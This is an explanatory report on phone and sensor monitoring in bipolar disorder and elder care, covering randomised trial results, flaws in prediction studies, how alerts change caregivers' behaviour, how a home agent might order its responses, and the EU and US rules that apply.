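Bipolar disorder should suit early warning, because people move between depression, mania (abnormally high mood and energy) and periods of being well, and each affects sleep and activity. A Danish research group has tested phone monitoring in several randomised trials. *Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (2015) reports on the first, MONARCA I. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019) reports on MONARCA II. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, 2026) reports on the most recent, SmartBipolar.

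In both MONARCA trials, patients rated their mood, sleep and other symptoms every day while the phone collected some data passively. A nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse.

| Trial | Patients | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 67 | 6 months | Monitoring with a nurse, or ordinary phone use | No overall effect on symptoms |
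| MONARCA II | 129 | 9 months | Monitoring with a nurse, or standard treatment | No significant effect on depression or mania |
| SmartBipolar | 201 | 6 months | Monitoring with therapy exercises and clinical feedback, the same without feedback, or monitoring alone | No difference in mood instability |

Everyone in SmartBipolar was monitored, so the trial tested the effect of adding feedback and exercises. Only the MONARCA trials compared monitoring with no monitoring, and both found a possible sign of harm. Secondary analyses of MONARCA I suggested that monitoring reduced manic symptoms but might prolong depressive ones, according to *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions*. In MONARCA II, monitored patients had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. They also reported a better quality of life and less stress.

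The evidence of harm is weak because it comes from secondary analyses. Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, pooled six comparisons with 873 bipolar patients and found no effect on depression and a small reduction in mania that could have been due to chance. They found no good evidence on relapse or readmission. Another Danish trial was designed to measure readmission, but 53% of its control group dropped out, compared with 22% of the monitored group. If monitoring does worsen depression in some people, the cause may be the daily questions, which purely passive monitoring would avoid. Some patients say these questions remind them of their illness.

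Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert (2026), in *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life*, conclude that every randomised trial using phone data to predict and prevent bipolar episodes has failed, although observational studies report accuracy above 95%. They blame the design of both kinds of study.

The MONARCA trials were too short. Each patient had an estimated chance of less than 20% of having a new episode during the study. At that rate, fewer than 26 of the 129 patients in MONARCA II would have had one, so the nurses had few episodes to prevent. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues recommend studies long enough for at least half of the patients to have an episode.

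The results of the observational studies were too optimistic. Some studies tested thousands of features, such as a set of 6,552 voice measures. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 330 of these would seem to predict relapse by chance. Others compared each day with the patient's average over the whole study, which nobody could know during a live trial because it includes future days. For example, if a man walks 6,000 steps a day until June and 2,000 a day for the rest of the year, his average is about 4,000. His spring days then look unusually active, and a model could learn that unusually active days come before a depression.

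Symptoms did not improve in MONARCA even though the nurses also had the patients' own daily ratings, which are usually a better indicator of mood than sensor data. This gives some reason to doubt that a better predictor would help, though the criticisms above do not rule it out.

### Support timed by phone data

An app can respond itself instead of alerting a nurse, for example by suggesting a breathing exercise when someone seems stressed. Researchers call this a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) reviewed 23 studies with 2,563 participants and found an average benefit over control groups of 0.15 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person who used such an app would be doing better than a random person in a control group about 54% of the time. The effect on wellbeing,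 as opposed to symptoms of illness, was 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

Only eight of the 23 interventions adapted to the person's current state. The rest used simpler rules, such as prompts at fixed times, so the average is weak evidence about whether sensing adds anything. Von Lützow and colleagues also report a larger effect of 0.65 at follow-up, one to six months later, but this compares treated people with their own earlier scores, so it includes any recovery that would have happened anyway.

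Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, tested the timing of prompts. In two trials, 110 healthy young adults wore a heart sensor for four days. On the first day, software measured how each person's heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, changed with movement. It then sent prompts whenever variability had been clearly lower than expected for at least 13 of the past 28 minutes, and also at random times. After each prompt, people did a one-minute breathing or attention exercise.

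People felt slightly less stressed afterwards, with average ratings in the first trial falling from 2.23 to 2.11 on a five-point scale. Most users would care about this feeling of stress, and it fell no more when the heart signal triggered the prompt than when the prompt came at random. Heart rate variability rose more after the sensor-triggered prompts, but part of that rise may have happened anyway, because those prompts came when variability was unusually low and would tend to recover without any exercise.

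### How alerts change the people who receive them

A detector's published miss rate assumes that someone acts on every alarm, but false alarms can lead people to give up the system, and they then lose the correct alerts too. Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019), in *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, interviewed 41 residents, relatives and staff in six US housing blocks for older people on low incomes. The housing organisation offered residents QuietCare, a system that raised an alert if, for instance, nobody came through the bedroom door in the morning. At the time of the study, 23 residents used it and eight had given it up in the past year. Frequent false alerts were one reason that Korean and Chinese American residents gave it up, because they did not want to trouble their children.

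The older UK pilot in which 46 of 61 alerts were false had a similar effect on residents' trust in the system. These studies show that people lose patience with false alerts, but do not measure how many genuine alerts go unanswered as a result.

The opposite risk is that relatives and professionals take a lack of alerts as good news and check less often. Steventon and colleagues raised this concern about paid home care, though their trial results are somewhat reassuring. The telecare group received home care for an average of 15.41 weeks of the year and the comparison group for 15.36, so councils do not seem to have withdrawn it. However, a week counted whether it contained one visit or 20, and the researchers did not record how often relatives called. The mother and son did once go two weeks without a phone call while the summaries kept arriving, but one family's experience doesn't show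 how common this is.

Suppose a daughter calls her father every evening and would discover 70 of every 100 emergencies within a day. She then installs a system that detects 60 of every 100, independently of whether she would discover them.

| What the daughter does | Emergencies discovered within a day |
|---|---|
| Rings every evening, with no system | 70 |
| Rings every evening and acts on every alert | 88 |
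| Rings every evening but ignores half the alerts | 79 |
| Acts on every alert but stops ringing | 60 |
| Ignores half the alerts and rings half as often | About 54 |

In the last row, ringing half as often is assumed to halve the share she discovers. The same detector can therefore make the father safer or less safe, depending on what she does. A trial of such a system should count relatives' calls and visits as well as alarms.

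### An agent with four options

Consumer assistants in late 2026 can use accounts the user connects to search mail and calendars, send messages and make purchases. Some can also read health data. Some watches already call emergency services after a hard fall if the wearer doesn't respond. An agent that combined these abilities with sensors in the home could act on a judgment about someone's wellbeing before any person had seen it.

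Suppose a man of 78 lives alone and usually makes breakfast by eight. By ten one morning, his watch has recorded no steps and the kitchen sensor has detected nothing. He may have fallen, or he may have left early for an appointment with his watch still on the charger. The agent can ask him, tell his daughter, call emergency services or do nothing.

| Action | Harm if he is fine | Harm if he is in trouble |
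|---|---|---|
| Ask him | A brief interruption | Help comes later, or not at all if he says he is fine |
| Tell his daughter | She worries, and may learn something he wanted to keep private | She may miss the message while the agent treats the matter as settled |
| Call emergency services | Strangers arrive and may break down the door, and a crew is unavailable to others | Little, unless he did not want such help |
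| Do nothing | None | He stays on the floor, and his daughter takes the silence as a good sign |

The order of the actions matters as much as the choice between them. If he is in trouble on five of 100 such mornings, an agent that called an ambulance every time would make 95 needless calls. If it asked him first, he might answer on 80 of the 95 good mornings. On the five bad ones, he might fail to answer four times and once say he is fine because he doesn't want a fuss. That would leave 19 unanswered mornings, and he would be in trouble on four of them, or 21% instead of 5%. If his daughter could explain 12 of the 15 harmless silences, the agent would call an ambulance on the remaining seven mornings, and four of those calls would be needed. It would avoid 92 needless calls, but it would miss one emergency and delay help in the other four.

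Monitoring centre staff already work in this order. Staff at the QuietCare call centre tried to reach the resident first, then the family, and in some cases called an ambulance if they couldn't reach anyone.

How long a system waits before raising an alarm should depend on how strong the evidence is. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog that watches for signs of an emergency and asks "Are you okay?". Each sign has a weight: 0.55 for a sudden drop of the body, 0.50 for words such as "I fell", 0.35 for lying down for a long time and 0.25 for closed eyes. If the total is below 0.70, the robot waits 60 seconds for an answer before it raises the alarm. From 0.70 it waits 40 seconds, and from 0.90 it waits 20. A person who drops suddenly and then stays down scores 0.90. Someone lying down for a long time with closed eyes scores only 0.60, because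 they may be asleep.

The researchers chose these weights by judgment, and tested the system in 105 automated runs and 25 staged trials by one researcher. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but they don't show whether the rules suit real emergencies. Asking the person can also give false reassurance. If the person says "okay", the robot ends the check and ignores their lying position until they get up. A proud man who says he is okay and then finds he cannot stand would not get a second check just for staying on the floor, though a call for help would still work. Research that Meng and colleagues cite suggests that many older people don't use their call alarms in an emergency partly because they do not want to burden others. They might tell a robot that they are fine for the same reason.

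If the agent suspects suicidal thoughts instead of a fall, asking him still has little downside, but contacting others is riskier because the daughter may be part of what is distressing him and an emergency call may bring police. Passive data are also a much weaker guide to suicidal thoughts than to whether someone has moved, so an agent that called the police based on such data would usually send them to someone in no immediate danger.

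### Which harms have evidence behind them

Unneeded checks by officials are well documented. In Seoul, officials were supposed to call or visit after every smart-plug signal, but only about one signal in 300 led them to a real emergency. The risk that an AI agent's reading of sensor data could trigger a violent or traumatic police visit is so far supported by argument, not documented cases.

The same is true of an agent that tells a relative about someone's low mood without permission. But Berridge and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people who agree to monitoring want everything that follows from it. Asian residents often accepted the sensors largely to please the social worker who offered them. Some Chinese- and Korean-born residents did not want early rescue if they became severely ill, and said, "When the time comes, I am ready." An agent that treated their enrollment as consent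 to rescue would call an ambulance against their wishes.

Monitoring can change people's behaviour. *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and Subjective Data in Affective Disorders* describes interviews with 21 patients who had tracked their moods with a phone and movement sensors. Half reported changing what they did, mostly by exercising more. That is a benefit if the exercise helps them, but people might also act to look well. A father who knows that his daughter gets an alert if the kitchen is quiet at nine could get out of bed with a fever, open the fridge and lie down again. This is plausible, but the interviews do not show people doing it.

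An agent's actions can also alter the data it uses to judge someone. A mild form of this has already happened in research, where opening an app to answer a survey restarted the phone's location recording. An agent could affect the data more often. If it switches on the lights at dusk, a smart plug records activity that wasn't the resident's. If it sends him a message every morning and he picks up the phone to dismiss it, the log records him as up and using his phone.

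When people act on a model's alerts and prevent the predicted outcome, the model can look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patient-weeks, 20 of which would have ended in relapse, and nurses prevent ten of the relapses. The records then show only ten correct alarms, and a model retrained on them would estimate the risk of relapse at 10% instead of 20%. Developers therefore need to log every action along with the sensor data. For harmless actions such as a breathing exercise, they can also randomize whether the agent acts and compare the results.

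### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would not cover a father's home. The Act treats emotion recognition elsewhere as a high-risk use, which brings extra duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

These rules apply only if the system infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which the Act defines as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Heart rate clearly fits this definition. The Commission's guidelines on the ban also count the way someone types, but not what they write. GPS and app-use data are harder to classify. They show where a phone was and what someone opened, so the more natural reading is that neither is biometric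 by itself. But it could be argued that a detailed daily routine is biometric, because it is a pattern of behaviour and distinctive enough that a simple model could often pick out one student's record from 705. Until a court or regulator settles this, a company that infers sadness from watch data may face stricter rules than one that infers it from a phone's movements, even if the phone-based inference is less accurate.

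The Act's definition of emotion recognition also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it does not cover systems that detect falls or infections. Those systems may still be medical devices under separate EU rules.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose or treat disease, but generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. Its revised guidance of January 2026 extends this approach to some non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, as long as the maker offers them for wellness, not diagnosis or treatment. An app that reports a user's sleep and stress can therefore reach the market without the FDA checking how often it is wrong, but an app that claims to detect depression is making a medical claim, which the FDA regulates. Also in January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software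 that supports clinical decisions, but the exemption it describes is for software that advises health professionals, so it doesn't cover a program that tells a daughter whether her father is ill.

The wellness policy is based on what a maker claims and how risky the product is, so it does not fully address false reassurance. For example, a relative may rely on the message "a restful day" as if a doctor had said it, even though it is not a diagnosis.

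Privacy law also depends on who holds the data. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. It usually does not cover a watch or chatbot company, even if a user gives the company hospital records. The Federal Trade Commission requires many health apps to notify users after disclosing their health data without permission. Washington State requires consent to collect or share health data beyond what a requested service needs. Its law includes health information that a company infers from other data, so it could cover a guess about depression based on location.

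The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats information about health as a special category that companies may normally use only with explicit consent or under a listed exception. One exception lets them use it to protect someone's life when that person cannot consent. This could justify an agent giving an unconscious man's location to an ambulance crew, but it would not justify telling a conscious man's daughter that he has seemed low this week, because the agent could have asked for his consent.

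A company can deal with much of this by asking the user, while he is well, whom the agent may contact, what it may tell them and what should happen if he doesn't answer. He might let the agent tell his daughter that he hasn't replied since nine but not what it infers about his mood. She would then know enough to ring him or send a neighbour with a key.
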